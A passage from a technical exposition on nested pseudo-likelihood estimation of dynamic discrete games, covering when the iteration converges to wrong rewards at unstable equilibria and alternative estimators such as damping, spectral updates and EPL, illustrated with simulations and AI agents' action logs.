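- With unlimited data and P near its true value, the pseudo-likelihood has a single, properly curved peak in θ.
- With unlimited data, no other NPL fixed point lies arbitrarily close to the true one, and the mapping from one iteration's P to the next crosses the 45-degree line there instead of merely touching it. Sampling noise shifts the mapping a little. A curve that crosses the line will still cross it nearby, but a curve that only touches it may come away from it altogether.

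The proof explains why the analyst chooses the fixed point with the highest pseudo-likelihood. With unlimited data, no choice probabilities can predict the actions better than those that generated them, so the true pair has a higher pseudo-likelihood than any other fixed point. If the true pair is the only fixed point with unlimited data, the analyst can use any fixed point found in a long log.

The starting guess does not have to be consistent, which matters when the analyst has no good first-step estimate. But the theorem is about the estimator and does not establish whether the algorithm will reach that estimator. In Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's version of the shared-resource game with θ = −2, the algorithm converges to the wrong value.

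### When iteration improves precision

With one agent and a consistent initial estimate, every iteration produces an estimate as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples, as Dearing and Blevins note, but this is not true in games.

Aguirregabiria and Mira give a sufficient condition for the NPL estimator to be more precise than even a two-step estimator that uses the true P. The matrix of derivatives of all best responses with respect to all choice probabilities, evaluated at the data's equilibrium, must have all its eigenvalues between 0 and 1. This condition is of little practical help. At an equilibrium, an agent's best response does not react to small changes in its own policy, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

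Aguirregabiria and Marcoux state a looser condition, that NPL beats the ordinary two-step estimator if the spectral radius of the NPL mapping is below one. Even then, NPL may be no more precise. In the shared-resource game with θ = −0.5, the spectral radius is one half, but with 100 periods both estimators have a standard error of 0.075, compared with 0.05 if P were known. This is because the two-step estimate already depends, to a first approximation, only on the agents' average frequency of use, and the equilibrium condition adds no information about that frequency.

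Iterating does not necessarily reduce the large-sample variance. A better reason to iterate is that it can reduce bias when the logs are short, and the evidence for this comes from simulations.

### Several equilibria, one fixed point

A game with five equilibria need not have five NPL fixed points. An equilibrium of the game at the true θ is an NPL fixed point only if that θ also best explains the log when the agents respond to that equilibrium. The log comes from one equilibrium, so the others will usually not meet this condition.

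The clearest case is a model with exactly as many parameters as free choice probabilities. Aguirregabiria and Mira study two identical firms in a market of constant size. The state records which firms were open last period, so a symmetric equilibrium has four free probabilities. There are four parameters: the profit from operating, the fixed cost, the entry cost, and an extra entry cost if the rival is already open. For any starting P, some θ makes the predicted probabilities equal the observed frequencies exactly, provided the regressors are not collinear. Step 1 finds that θ, and step 2 returns the frequencies. The second iteration starts from those frequencies and gives the final θ. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler found at least five equilibria in one version of this game, yet it has a single NPL fixed point, which the algorithm reaches in two iterations from any starting P.

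The fishing example has two free probabilities and two parameters, so it behaves in the same way. Suppose the analyst starts from the wrong guess that the agent fishes half the time in both states. The first iteration gives rewards of 0.99 for fishing a full stock and −1.21 for fishing a low one. These are wrong because the analyst used the wrong guess to value the future, but they reproduce the observed frequencies of 0.5 and 0.1. The second iteration uses those frequencies to value the future and gives the correct rewards of 0.53 and −1.67.

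In this special case the NPL estimate is the same as the two-step estimate from frequencies, so iterating helps only if the starting probabilities are poor. Most models have far fewer parameters than probabilities. They may have several NPL fixed points, and there is no general way to rule this out in advance.

### Simulations with five firms

Aguirregabiria and Mira tested the method on a game in which five firms decide each period whether to operate in a market. The market has five possible sizes, and the state also records which firms were open last period, so there are 5 × 2⁵ = 160 states and 800 choice probabilities, one per firm in each state. An open firm earns the log of market size, minus θ_RN · log(1 + number of open rivals), minus a fixed cost that ranges from 1.9 for the first firm to 1.5 for the fifth. An open firm that was closed last period also pays an entry cost. The shocks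 follow a Gumbel distribution, and the discount factor is 0.95.

The six designs differed in entry costs and in θ_RN, the effect of rivals. In an average market, a first rival reduces a monopolist's earnings before costs by 63% at θ_RN = 1 and by 126% at θ_RN = 2. Each design had 1,000 samples of 400 markets, with one decision per firm in each market. Each state therefore had 2.5 markets on average, so most observed frequencies were 0 or 1.

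The table shows the average estimate of the effect of rivals. For the logit column, the first step smooths the data by fitting one logit per firm, with market size and the firms' previous status as predictors. The last column gives the median number of NPL iterations when the algorithm starts from frequencies, from the logits and from random numbers.

| Entry cost | True effect of rivals | Two-step, true P | Two-step, frequencies | Two-step, logit | NPL | Iterations |
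|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.200 | −0.009 | 0.036 | 8, 4, 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.007 | 0.095 | 0.915 | 1.050 | 11, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.027 | 2.070 | 1.792 | 27, 19, 23 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.063 | 0.127 | 0.571 | 1.047 | 16, 8, 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.006 | 0.181 | 0.971 | 1.027 | 12, 7, 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.006 | 0.206 | 0.992 | 1.009 | 13, 9, 10 |

The frequency-based estimate is close to zero in every design. With an entry cost of 1, it falls as the true effect rises from 0 to 2. An analyst using it would conclude that the firms hardly care about one another, even in the design where this effect is strongest. First-step noise hides almost all of the firms' response to their rivals. The estimates also vary little from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error does not reveal the bias.

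NPL removes most of this bias. With the strongest interaction, its average estimate is 1.792, about 10% too low, and its root mean squared error is 11% below that of the estimator that uses the true P. Across all designs and parameters, NPL's root mean squared error is at most 27% above that estimator's.

The logit first step also does well without iteration. The true choice probabilities do not follow its formula exactly, but the resulting bias is small and matters much less than the noise the logit removes. It is less reliable when the firms interact strongly, where its estimates have a standard deviation of 1.11 against 0.67 for NPL, and when there are no entry costs, where they average little more than half the true value. Aguirregabiria and Mira acknowledge that raw frequencies are a weak competitor in samples this small and that smoothing or moment conditions might narrow the gap. A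 sensible procedure is to start from a smoothed first step, which also needs the fewest iterations, and then iterate.

The simulations are less reassuring about convergence, even though the algorithm converged in all 6,000 samples, and to the same estimates from every start. Aguirregabiria and Mira used repeated best responses, starting with every probability at 0.5, to compute the equilibrium that generated the data. This procedure can converge only to an equilibrium that is stable under best responses, and the NPL algorithm updates its probabilities in much the same way. They mention this as a possible reason for their good results.

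The simulations may not have involved multiple equilibria. When Aguirregabiria and Marcoux returned to this game with an entry cost of 1, they ran an equilibrium solver from 100 random starting points for each of four values of θ_RN between 1 and 4, and always found the same equilibrium. The algorithm also performed worse in their simulations, converging within 100 iterations in only 58% of 500 new samples of 400 markets with θ_RN = 2. The average estimate was 1.37 across the converged runs and 1.84 across all runs, including those stopped at 100 iterations. The NPL estimator itself, which they computed by another method, averaged 2.09. The estimator therefore performs well in this design, but the algorithm does not reliably compute it.

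An analyst who can read the exact action probabilities from the AI agents' networks should not iterate, because that would replace known probabilities with the model's predictions. NPL is useful when only a log is available and many states appear in it rarely.

### Markets with hidden types

Frequencies are no use as a first step if markets differ in some lasting way that the agents can see and the analyst cannot, because they average over markets of different types. NPL can still work, since it does not need a consistent start. Aguirregabiria and Mira assume a known number of hidden types, where type l occurs with probability w_l and has its own choice probabilities P_l. The pseudo-likelihood of the log is then

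Σ log { Σ w_l · p*(x₁ | P_l) ∏ Ψᵢ(aᵢₜ | xₜ; θ, P_l, l) },

where the outer sum runs over markets, the inner sum over types, and the product over agents and periods.

The term p*(x₁ | P_l) is the long-run share of time that a market of type l spends in the state where its record begins. It is included because the starting state is evidence about the market's type. For example, a town that already has four bookstores when the data start is probably a good town for bookstores.

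Each iteration now starts with an extra step, in which the analyst solves a linear system for each type's long-run shares. The analyst then maximises the pseudo-likelihood over θ and the type probabilities, and updates each P_l by one best response. The long-run shares depend on P_l but not on θ, so they stay fixed during the maximisation.

The types can also represent different equilibria among markets with identical payoffs, but the starting guess then matters more. If two types have the same payoffs and start with the same choice probabilities, every update changes them in the same way, so the algorithm can never separate them. An analyst looking for different conventions among unlabelled training runs would therefore have to start each type from a different policy.

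Aguirregabiria and Mira applied the method to tax records of Chilean shops from 1994 to 1999, covering 189 small towns and five kinds of business: restaurants, gas stations, bookstores, shoe shops and fish shops. They represented a town's profitability with 21 hidden types, spaced so that the types added only one parameter, the spread between them. Without hidden types, the estimates implied that rivals increase the profits of gas stations and shoe shops. This implausible result probably arose because good towns attract many shops. With hidden types, a second firm in a median-sized town lowers the first one's variable profit by between 5.9% for bookstores and 11.4% for fish shops. Fixed costs take up 59% of a monopolist's variable profit for restaurants and 85% for bookstores, which helps explain why there are so many restaurants. The hidden types account for 24% to 64% of the variation in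 monopoly profits across towns. The algorithm again reached the same fixed point from every start. This application shows that the method is practical and gives plausible answers, but it can't confirm that they are right because the true parameters are unknown.

### Agents that move one at a time

*Nested Pseudo Likelihood Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Kim, 2023) adapts the algorithm to continuous-time games, in which agents never move simultaneously. The two steps are the same, but the likelihood uses the rates at which agents change the state. If the data are only periodic snapshots, the likelihood sums over all the sequences of moves that could have led from one snapshot to the next.

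In a continuous-time version of the five-firm game, with 100 samples per design, the algorithm reached the same estimates within 20 iterations from every start. Iteration also seems more stable in this setting. In the discrete-time game, the spectral radius of the best-response mapping passes one when the effect of rivals reaches about 2.2, but in the continuous-time game it is only 0.6 at an effect of 5. The effect of rivals does not mean quite the same thing in the two models, but Blevins and Kim found an even larger difference when they fitted both to the same data. They caution that unstable equilibria can still occur when agents take turns.

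Assuming the wrong timing of moves can produce large errors in the estimates. Blevins and Kim simulated firms that move one at a time, with a true entry cost of 1 and a true rival effect of 2, and fitted the simultaneous-move model to regular snapshots. The estimates averaged 2.17 for the entry cost and 0.92 for the rival effect. Suppose one firm enters an empty market early in a period and a second firm then stays out because of it. Under the simultaneous-move model, the second firm appears to have turned down an empty market, which raises the estimated entry cost. The same error would arise for programs that act asynchronously if their log held only periodic snapshots, so the log should record the time of every action.

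## When the iteration settles on the wrong rewards

The NPL algorithm works in the shared-resource game when the agents interact weakly. It fails when θ = −2 and the log comes from the symmetric equilibrium. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the iterations converge and reach the same θ from almost any starting guess.

### A run that converges to −1

In the log from the two-step example, agent 1 uses the resource in 34 of 100 periods and agent 2 in 32. The table shows the algorithm's steps starting from these frequencies. The last column is the log pseudo-likelihood per period.

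| Round | θ | P₁ | P₂ | Gap | Log pseudo-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.340 | 0.320 | 0.020 | |
| 1 | −2.03 | 0.351 | 0.310 | 0.041 | −1.27 |
| 2 | −2.01 | 0.375 | 0.293 | 0.082 | −1.27 |
| 3 | −1.96 | 0.426 | 0.266 | 0.160 | −1.29 |
| 4 | −1.79 | 0.524 | 0.237 | 0.287 | −1.35 |
| 5 | −1.50 | 0.646 | 0.217 | 0.429 | −1.49 |
| 6 | −1.23 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.525 | −1.64 |
| 8 | −1.03 | 0.789 | 0.204 | 0.585 | −1.77 |
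| Limit | −1.00 | 0.797 | 0.203 | 0.593 | −1.79 |

The first round gives a good estimate. But the gap between the two agents, which is only sampling noise, doubles in each of the first few rounds, and θ then drifts towards −1. At the limit, agent 1's estimated probability of using the resource is 80%, although it used the resource 34% of the time in the log.

The iteration converges to an equilibrium of a game whose rewards differ from the true ones. When θ = −1, agent 1's best response is P₁ = 1 − P₂, so any two probabilities that sum to one form an equilibrium. The algorithm stops at the pair for which no other θ fits the log better.

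A starting guess with agent 2 ahead leads to the near mirror image, (0.21, 0.79), and again to θ = −1. The two false fixed points would be exact mirror images if both observed frequencies were exactly 1/3. An analyst who follows the usual advice to try many starting guesses will therefore see the same θ every time and may conclude that the estimate is unique.

This log also has the true fixed point, with both agents at 0.33 and θ = −2.03. Its log pseudo-likelihood is −1.27 per period, compared with −1.79 and −1.81 at the false fixed points. Over 100 periods, the difference from the better false point adds up to 52, so the log is more than 10²² times as probable at the true fixed point. The NPL estimator therefore gives −2.03 and remains consistent, but the algorithm reaches the true fixed point only from a starting guess with P₁ exactly equal to P₂.

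More data does not help. The two agents' counts coincide in about 6% of logs with 100 periods and in 0.6% of logs with 10,000. A longer log starts the algorithm closer to the true fixed point, but this only delays the drift, because a gap one tenth as large takes three or four more rounds to grow to the same size. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler prove that, as the log grows, the limit of the iterations converges to −1 for every true θ between −10 and −1, so an analyst would report the same penalty whether the true θ was −1.5 or −9.

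If the analyst instead stops after a fixed number of rounds, the estimate converges to the truth as the log grows. But Dearing and Blevins find in their simulations that substantial bias appears after only a few rounds when the equilibrium that produced the data is unstable.

### Why the gap grows

Suppose first that the analyst's probabilities for both agents are too high by the same small amount. A slightly smaller penalty then fits the log, and the best responses under that penalty return to one third in one step.

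Now suppose that P₁ is too high by d and P₂ too low by d. The agents share one θ, and no change in θ can correct both errors, so the estimate stays near −2. Because agent 2 seems to use the resource d less often, agent 1's best response is to use it 2d more often. Agent 2's best response is likewise to use it 2d less often, so both errors double.

If the analyst allowed each agent its own θ, the algorithm would stay at the observed frequencies and return −2.06 and −2.00. The iteration fails because the analyst assumes equal rewards, even though that assumption is true here.

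With a single agent, the derivative of Ψ with respect to the agent's own policy is zero at the solution, so each round removes almost all of the remaining error. In a game, the derivatives with respect to the other agents' policies are not zero.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2012), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models With a Fixed Point Constraint*, analysed the general condition for convergence. Let P* be the choice probabilities at the NPL estimator. In the working version of that article, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) show that near P* one round changes the error according to

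P̂ₖ − P* ≈ M Ψ_P (P̂ₖ₋₁ − P*).

Here Ψ_P is the matrix of derivatives of all best responses with respect to all choice probabilities, and M removes the part of the error that the new estimate of θ can absorb. Whether the error eventually shrinks near the fixed point depends on the spectral radius of MΨ_P, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

If the radius is below one, the algorithm converges to the NPL estimator from any starting guess that is close enough. If it is above one, at least one kind of error grows from round to round, so the algorithm can approach the estimator only from a set of starting guesses with zero volume, such as the line P₁ = P₂ in the example. If it is exactly one, this approximation does not determine whether the algorithm converges.

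The shared-resource game has eigenvalues 0, for an error common to both agents, and −θ, for the gap between them. The second eigenvalue is 2 when θ = −2. When θ = −0.5 it is 0.5, which is why the gap roughly halved in each round of the earlier run.

Besides converging to a wrong fixed point, the algorithm can enter a permanent cycle or never settle at all. An analyst who sees a cycle knows that something is wrong, whereas convergence to a wrong fixed point can go unnoticed. Kasahara and Shimotsu simulated an entry game with three firms and found that the algorithm converged when the effect of rivals was 2 but diverged when it was 4. When the effect was 4, the estimates after 50 rounds had a larger root mean squared error than the ordinary two-step estimates, even with 8,000 observations.

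Most models have far more choice probabilities than reward parameters. Kasahara and Shimotsu's game, for example, has 144 choice probabilities and only two estimated reward parameters. Re-estimating θ therefore removes very little of the error, and the radius of the NPL mapping is close to that of Ψ alone. As a result, the algorithm fails at roughly the same equilibria that repeated best responses would move away from.

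### Failures at stable equilibria

The condition so far assumes an endless log. Aguirregabiria and Marcoux point out that in practice, whether the algorithm converges depends on the radius in the finite log being used, which varies from sample to sample. They use this to explain why the algorithm sometimes failed in an earlier simulation study by Egesdal, Lai and Su, even though the data's equilibrium was stable.

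In the shared-resource game, the sample radius is the size of the estimated penalty. Suppose the true θ is −0.9, so that the equilibrium is unique and stable. The NPL estimate still falls below −1 in about a fifth of logs with 100 periods. In those logs the true fixed point is unstable and the algorithm goes to −1 instead, so it can never return a penalty larger than 1.

The failures therefore occur in the logs in which the interaction appears strongest, so dropping the runs that do not converge biases the remaining sample toward weaker interaction. This bias accounts for the low average among the converged runs in Aguirregabiria and Marcoux's five-firm simulations. They also find that this game, a common benchmark in econometrics, is close to unstable. Near the threshold, the chance of failure can remain substantial even in large samples.

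### The same rewards, two equilibria

Blevins and Jeong isolate the role of stability in a simulation that holds the rewards fixed and changes only the equilibrium. In their two-firm entry game, a firm alone in the market earns 2 per unit of time, and a second firm lowers each firm's profit by 4, so both lose money when both are active. The game then has the usual three equilibria, of which two are asymmetric and stable and one is symmetric and unstable.

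Blevins and Jeong simulated 200 markets for 25 units of time and repeated this 500 times, first with data from a stable equilibrium and then with data from the unstable one. They estimated the monopoly profit, the competition effect and the entry cost, treating the other parameters as known. For comparison, they included a game with a competition effect of −3, just short of the roughly −3.1 at which additional equilibria appear.

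One of the estimators was the continuous-time version of NPL. Another was maximum likelihood with a solver that finds one equilibrium for each θ and treats it as the only one. The table shows the average error in the competition effect. A positive error means competition appears weaker than it is.

| Data's equilibrium | True effect | Spectral radius | NPL, one round | NPL, converged | Likelihood assuming one equilibrium |
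|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | −3 | 0.968 | +0.010 | +0.011 | −0.006 |
| Stable, one of three | −4 | 0.065 | +0.042 | +0.009 | +0.334 |
| Unstable, one of three | −4 | 1.463 | +0.021 | +0.789 | −0.008 |

At the stable equilibrium, iterating improves an already good estimate. At the unstable equilibrium, the estimate after one round is nearly unbiased, but the converged estimate averages −3.21 and corresponds to the wrong equilibrium in all 500 repetitions. That average is close to −3.1, the value at which the game starts to have several equilibria. In the shared-resource game, the false estimate of −1 is exactly at the value where that game starts to have several equilibria.

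The estimator that assumes a single equilibrium fails in the opposite case, when the data come from a stable equilibrium. It selects the wrong equilibrium every time and estimates the monopoly profit at about 1.1 instead of 2. Its solver starts from values that treat the two firms alike, and every step preserves that symmetry, so it can find only the symmetric equilibrium, which is the unstable one. It succeeds in the last row only because the firms happened to play that equilibrium.

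All searches over θ began at the true parameters. This separates the choice of equilibrium from ordinary optimisation failures, but also makes every estimator look somewhat better than it would in real use.

### Checks before and after iterating

Blevins and Jeong recommend computing the spectral radius at the one-round estimate and iterating further only if it is below one. In a small game, the analyst can raise each choice probability slightly in turn, run one round, including re-estimating θ, and record how much every probability changes relative to an undisturbed round. Dividing these changes by the size of the disturbance gives a matrix, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In a large game this matrix is too big to compute, so the analyst can instead disturb all the probabilities at once, near the estimate, and measure how fast the disturbance grows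 from round to round, scaling it back to its original size each time. In the shared-resource log the growth factor is about 2.

This check inherits any error in the first step. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulations, two-step estimates from raw frequencies put the effect of rivals near zero when the true value was 2. At such an estimate the agents hardly respond to one another, so the computed radius would be close to zero and iterating would wrongly appear safe. A smoothed first step is better for this check. Because the radius is an estimate, the true value could exceed one even when the computed value is, say, 0.95. Resampling whole records and recomputing the radius each time shows how often it exceeds one.

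Slow convergence is another warning sign. In Blevins and Jeong's game with a radius of 0.968, NPL needed a median of 119 rounds, and one run in 500 had not converged after 2,000.

After iterating, the analyst should compare the fitted choice probabilities with the observed frequencies. In the shared-resource run, the fitted 0.80 for agent 1 is more than nine standard errors from the observed 0.34. When the log has only a few visits to each state, frequencies in single states are too noisy for this comparison, but each agent's overall rate of activity usually is not. The analyst should compare each agent separately, because mirror-image equilibria produce the same totals across agents.

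A large drop in the pseudo-likelihood is a similar warning sign. Some loss relative to the two-step estimate is normal, because the converged probabilities have to satisfy the equilibrium condition. Between the first round and the limit, the log pseudo-likelihood over all 100 periods fell by about 0.5 in the run with θ = −0.5, but by 52 in the run with θ = −2. Comparing only the converged runs with one another would not reveal this drop, since both false fixed points fit about equally badly.

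Different starting guesses are still worth trying, provided the analyst compares the choice probabilities as well as θ. The false limits all have θ = −1 but differ completely in which agent uses the resource. If the starting guess gives the agents equal probabilities, such as (0.5, 0.5), the iteration reaches the true fixed point within two rounds. But Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler note that this works only because the game is symmetric. If the agents' payoffs differed slightly, finding the right starting guesses would require solving a cubic equation, and in a realistic game nobody knows what the right guesses are.

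If one of these checks fails, the two-step estimate is usually safer to report. Another option is an iterative estimator that converges at unstable equilibria.

### Do agents play unstable equilibria?

How much this matters depends on which equilibria agents reach. The case for relying on NPL is that agents who find an equilibrium by repeatedly responding to one another will not stay at an unstable one, because any small deviation grows. Aguirregabiria and Mira's runs all converged, which fits this view. But their simulated data could come only from stable equilibria, and convergence on the Chilean data does not show that the algorithm reached the right estimates.

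Blevins and Jeong's search also gives some support. Among the games with a single equilibrium, 99.999% had a stable one, and nearly every game with several equilibria had two stable ones. (Stability here means stability under repeated updating of the firms' values, which is not quite the NPL condition, although the two agreed in every case they compared.) But in 0.45% of the games with several equilibria, none was stable, so if the agents in such a game are in equilibrium, it must be an unstable one. These games had patient firms, infrequent decisions and strong competition.

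Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler reject stability under best responses as a way of predicting which equilibrium agents will play. An agent sees its rival's actions but not the rival's strategy. To learn that strategy, it would have to average over many past periods, and an agent that acts on such averages no longer follows a Markov strategy, which the model requires. They add that the symmetric equilibrium of their game is evolutionarily stable, meaning that if almost everyone in a large population uses the resource a third of the time, a small group that behaves differently earns less. They also cite their 2008 study of a dynamic entry game, in which NPL converged to wrong values for three of the five equilibria. The study shows that the problem also arises in richer games, but it does not show how often real firms play those three equilibria.

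The objection about Markov strategies is weaker for trained software. A program can learn during training and then run with frozen weights, so its policy in the log may depend only on the current state even though a long history produced it. For such agents, it makes sense to ask which equilibria training can reach.

The answer depends on how the agents adjust. If at each step they move a fraction η of the way from their current policy to their best response, an error is multiplied by 1 − η + ηλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of Ψ_P. In the shared-resource game, the gap between the agents has λ = 2, so it grows by a factor of 1 + η at each step, however small η is. Two agents that learn separately will therefore leave the symmetric equilibrium.

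An error common to both agents has λ = −2. If both seem to use the resource too much, full best responses make both cut back too far, and the error doubles and changes sign. With small steps of size η, the error is multiplied by 1 − 3η instead, so it shrinks for any η below two thirds. Kasahara and Shimotsu caution that the convergence of Ψ need not match the stability of equilibria in the underlying economic model. In their three-firm game, for example, the eigenvalues that make NPL fail lie below −1, so the errors overshoot. Agents that adjusted gradually could settle at that equilibrium even though the NPL algorithm moves away from it.

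Developers also sometimes train one network to play every role. If a single network controls both agents, receives no input identifying which one it is controlling, and learns from each agent's own payoff, the gap between the agents is always zero. Only the common error remains, and gradual learning takes the network to the symmetric equilibrium, where each agent uses the resource a third of the time. NPL converges to −1 on the resulting log. An analyst who knows that the agents share a network can avoid this failure in this game by requiring P₁ = P₂ from the start, but one who has only the log would have to check for it.

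## Estimators that stay with the data's equilibrium

Stopping at the two-step estimate avoids the drift but keeps all the noise and bias of the first step. Econometricians have developed several estimators that use the equilibrium condition to improve on the two-step estimate, even when the data's equilibrium is unstable. Some change how NPL updates the choice probabilities, and others replace the best-response update.

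### Smaller steps and separate directions

Kasahara and Shimotsu's simplest fix is damping. After estimating θ, the analyst moves P only a fraction α of the way from its old value to the best response. As with agents that adjust gradually, the error's growth factor changes from λ to 1 − α + αλ. With α = 0.5 and λ = −1.5, the new factor is −0.25, so the error shrinks quickly instead of growing. Damping suits their three-firm game, where NPL fails because the best responses overshoot. A damped round takes no longer than an ordinary one, but errors that NPL would remove at once take several rounds to fade.

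Damping can't make the run converge in the shared-resource game, because the gap between the agents still grows by a factor of 1 + α. A negative α, which means stepping away from the best response, would shrink the gap. But it would also make the error common to both agents grow by a factor of 1 − α, so no single α shrinks both errors.

Kasahara and Shimotsu also propose a projection method, which takes a Newton step in the few directions where errors grow and uses the usual update in the rest. If P is off by e in one of the growing directions, an ordinary round turns the error into λe, so P moves by (λ − 1)e. The analyst can observe this movement, divide it by λ − 1 to recover e, and subtract e from the original P. In the shared-resource game, a gap of 0.04 grows to 0.08, so the movement is 0.04 and subtracting it from the original P closes the gap. The drawback is that the analyst has to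 find the growing directions, which takes derivatives or many extra rounds.

### Spectral updates

Aguirregabiria and Marcoux use spectral methods, which estimate a suitable step from the last two rounds and need no derivatives. Let R(P) be the change that one NPL round would make to P, including the new estimate of θ. A standard version of the update is

new P = P − s R(P), with s = (ΔP · ΔP) / (ΔP · ΔR),

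where ΔP and ΔR are the changes in P and R since the previous round, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Ordinary NPL always has s = −1. The spectral step can vary in length and can also go the other way.

In the 100-period log of the shared-resource game, the first NPL round gives probabilities of 0.351 and 0.310. A second round would widen the gap between the agents, to 0.375 and 0.293. The formula gives s = 0.99 from these two rounds, so the analyst starts from the first-round values and moves almost as far in the opposite direction, to 0.327 and 0.328. The next spectral step moves both agents slightly away from the true fixed point, to 0.325, because s still reflects the gap between them and not the error they share. The step after that reaches the fixed point, 0.33 for both.

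Each spectral round takes about as much computation as an NPL round, so the method remains practical in large games. However, the step formula does not favour one NPL fixed point over another, so the analyst still has to try several starting guesses and keep the result with the highest pseudo-likelihood. This comparison is now useful in the shared-resource game because the true fixed point can be among the results. Dearing and Blevins add that convergence can take many rounds and that the result is still the NPL estimator, not the maximum likelihood estimator.

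### Iterated minimum distance

Bugni and Bunting keep the best-response update but estimate θ by asymptotic least squares in each round. With the best weights, the estimate from every round has the same large-sample precision.

In a long log, the first estimate is already as precise as the later ones, so the only reason to iterate is to reduce bias in short logs. Dearing and Blevins doubt that iterating is safe when the equilibrium is unstable, because the choice probabilities still follow the NPL update. The shared-resource game supports their concern, because as long as θ stays near −2, one best response doubles the gap between the agents, whatever weights the analyst used to estimate θ.

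### A Newton step on every agent's values

Dearing and Blevins apply the Newton correction to every direction at once and build it into the estimation of θ. They call the method k-step efficient pseudo-likelihood (k-EPL, or EPL for short). It works with the action values v, which the softmax converts into choice probabilities.

In equilibrium, the values satisfy v = Φ(θ, v), where

Φᵢ(a, x; θ, v) = πᵢ(a, x) + β Σ fᵢ(x′ | x, a) log Σ exp(vᵢ(b, x′)),

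with the outer sum over next states and the inner one over agent i's actions b. (A constant for the average shock does not affect choices.) The expected reward πᵢ and the transition probabilities fᵢ depend on the other agents' choice probabilities, which come from their own values in v.

The analyst starts from consistent estimates θ̂ and v̂, usually the two-step estimate and the values it implies. Each round then has three steps.

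1. Compute J = I − Φ_v(θ̂, v̂), where Φ_v is the matrix of derivatives of all the agents' values with respect to one another.
2. For any trial θ, predict the values as v(θ) = v̂ − J⁻¹[v̂ − Φ(θ, v̂)], and choose the θ under which the resulting choice probabilities make the log most likely.
3. Replace θ̂ with this estimate and v̂ with the values predicted at it.

The term in square brackets measures how far v̂ is from being an equilibrium at the trial θ. EPL holds J fixed during the search and updates it only between rounds, whereas a full Newton step would recompute J for every trial θ.

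In the shared-resource game, the value of using the resource, before adding the private draw, is vᵢ = θPⱼ, and Pᵢ = 1 + vᵢ. In the results below, both algorithms start from the same two-step estimate.

| Further rounds | NPL: θ | P₁ | P₂ | EPL: θ | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.03 | 0.351 | 0.310 | −2.03 | 0.351 | 0.310 |
| 1 | −2.01 | 0.375 | 0.293 | −2.01 | 0.332 | 0.331 |
| 2 | −1.96 | 0.426 | 0.266 | −2.03 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

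EPL reaches the maximum likelihood estimate in two rounds. Like the projection method, it works at an unstable equilibrium because it divides each error's movement by λ − 1, which recovers the error's size whether λ is 2 or −3. The correction fails only when λ is exactly 1, because a best response then leaves the error unchanged and its size cannot be inferred. Dearing and Blevins exclude this case by requiring the equilibrium to be regular, meaning that J is invertible and the equilibrium is isolated from others at the same θ. The shared-resource game violates this condition at θ = −1, where the equilibria form a continuous line.

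At a regular equilibrium, a small error in v̂ or θ̂ has no first-order effect on v(θ). NPL has this zero-Jacobian property with a single agent but loses it in games. The property makes every round of EPL as precise as maximum likelihood in a long log, provided the starting estimates are consistent and reasonably accurate. It also speeds up convergence to the maximum likelihood estimate. With ordinary frequency estimates and N markets, the distance to that estimate is of order N^(−(k+1)/2) after k rounds, so each round reduces it by a factor of about √N, apart from constants.

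EPL also accounts for how the equilibrium shifts with θ. If the penalty in the shared-resource game falls from 2 to 1.9, each agent's best-response probability of using the resource rises by about 0.033 when its opponent's behaviour is held fixed. But each agent uses the resource less when its opponent uses it more, so the equilibrium probabilities rise by only 0.011. When searching over θ, NPL uses the change with the opponent fixed, whereas EPL uses the equilibrium change, as full maximum likelihood does.

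### Why the step uses values instead of probabilities

The same Newton step could update P directly. This makes no difference in the shared-resource game, because P and v differ only by a constant there, but it causes several problems in a softmax model.

If the rewards are linear in θ, so is Φ(θ, v̂) for a given v̂. The predicted values are therefore v(θ) = Aθ + b, and the analyst finds A and b by solving linear systems once per round. Each round then fits a concave logit or probit, as in the two-step estimate, with A as the regressors and b as a fixed offset.

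With a Newton step on probabilities, the best responses are no longer linear in θ, so the analyst has to solve a linear system at every trial θ, and the objective may have several peaks. The step can also produce numbers that are not probabilities. If an action has probability 0.05 and the linear correction lowers it by 0.10, the result is −0.05, which has no logarithm. The corresponding change in values lowers the log-odds from −2.94 to −5.05, which gives a probability of 0.006.

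### Simulations with two agents

Dearing and Blevins tested both algorithms on Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's 2008 entry game, which has two firms and several equilibria. They drew data from three of these equilibria in turn, with 250 or 1,000 markets and 1,000 replications each. NPL is stable at equilibrium (i) and unstable at (ii) and (iii).

At equilibrium (i), both NPL and EPL work. With 1,000 markets, NPL failed to converge in five data sets and EPL in one, and EPL had smaller bias and mean squared error. With 250 markets, EPL had larger bias for two of the three parameters but smaller mean squared error for all three. EPL's advantage is therefore modest when the equilibrium is stable and the log is short.

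At equilibrium (ii), converged NPL has a substantial bias that does not fall with more data. EPL's bias is about a tenth as large with 250 markets and a hundredth as large with 1,000. The table shows the average errors at equilibrium (iii) with 1,000 markets.

| Estimator | Monopoly profit (true 1.2) | Effect of a rival (true −2.4) | Payoff from entering (true −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL, one round | −0.042 | +0.095 | −0.028 |
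| NPL, converged | −0.210 | +0.681 | −0.315 |
| EPL, one round | −0.038 | +0.063 | −0.013 |
| EPL, converged | −0.000 | +0.004 | −0.004 |

Iterating improves EPL's estimates but makes NPL's much worse. NPL converged in 99.8% of these data sets, so a convergence check would have flagged almost none of its wrong estimates. Those estimates also vary little across data sets. The mean squared errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the estimated effect of a rival, compared with 0.31 for EPL. An analyst who resampled the data to get a standard error would probably conclude that NPL was the more precise method.

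They also simulated the game behind the shared-resource example, with a true θ of −2. Maximum likelihood and EPL both averaged −2.00, while NPL averaged −1.03.

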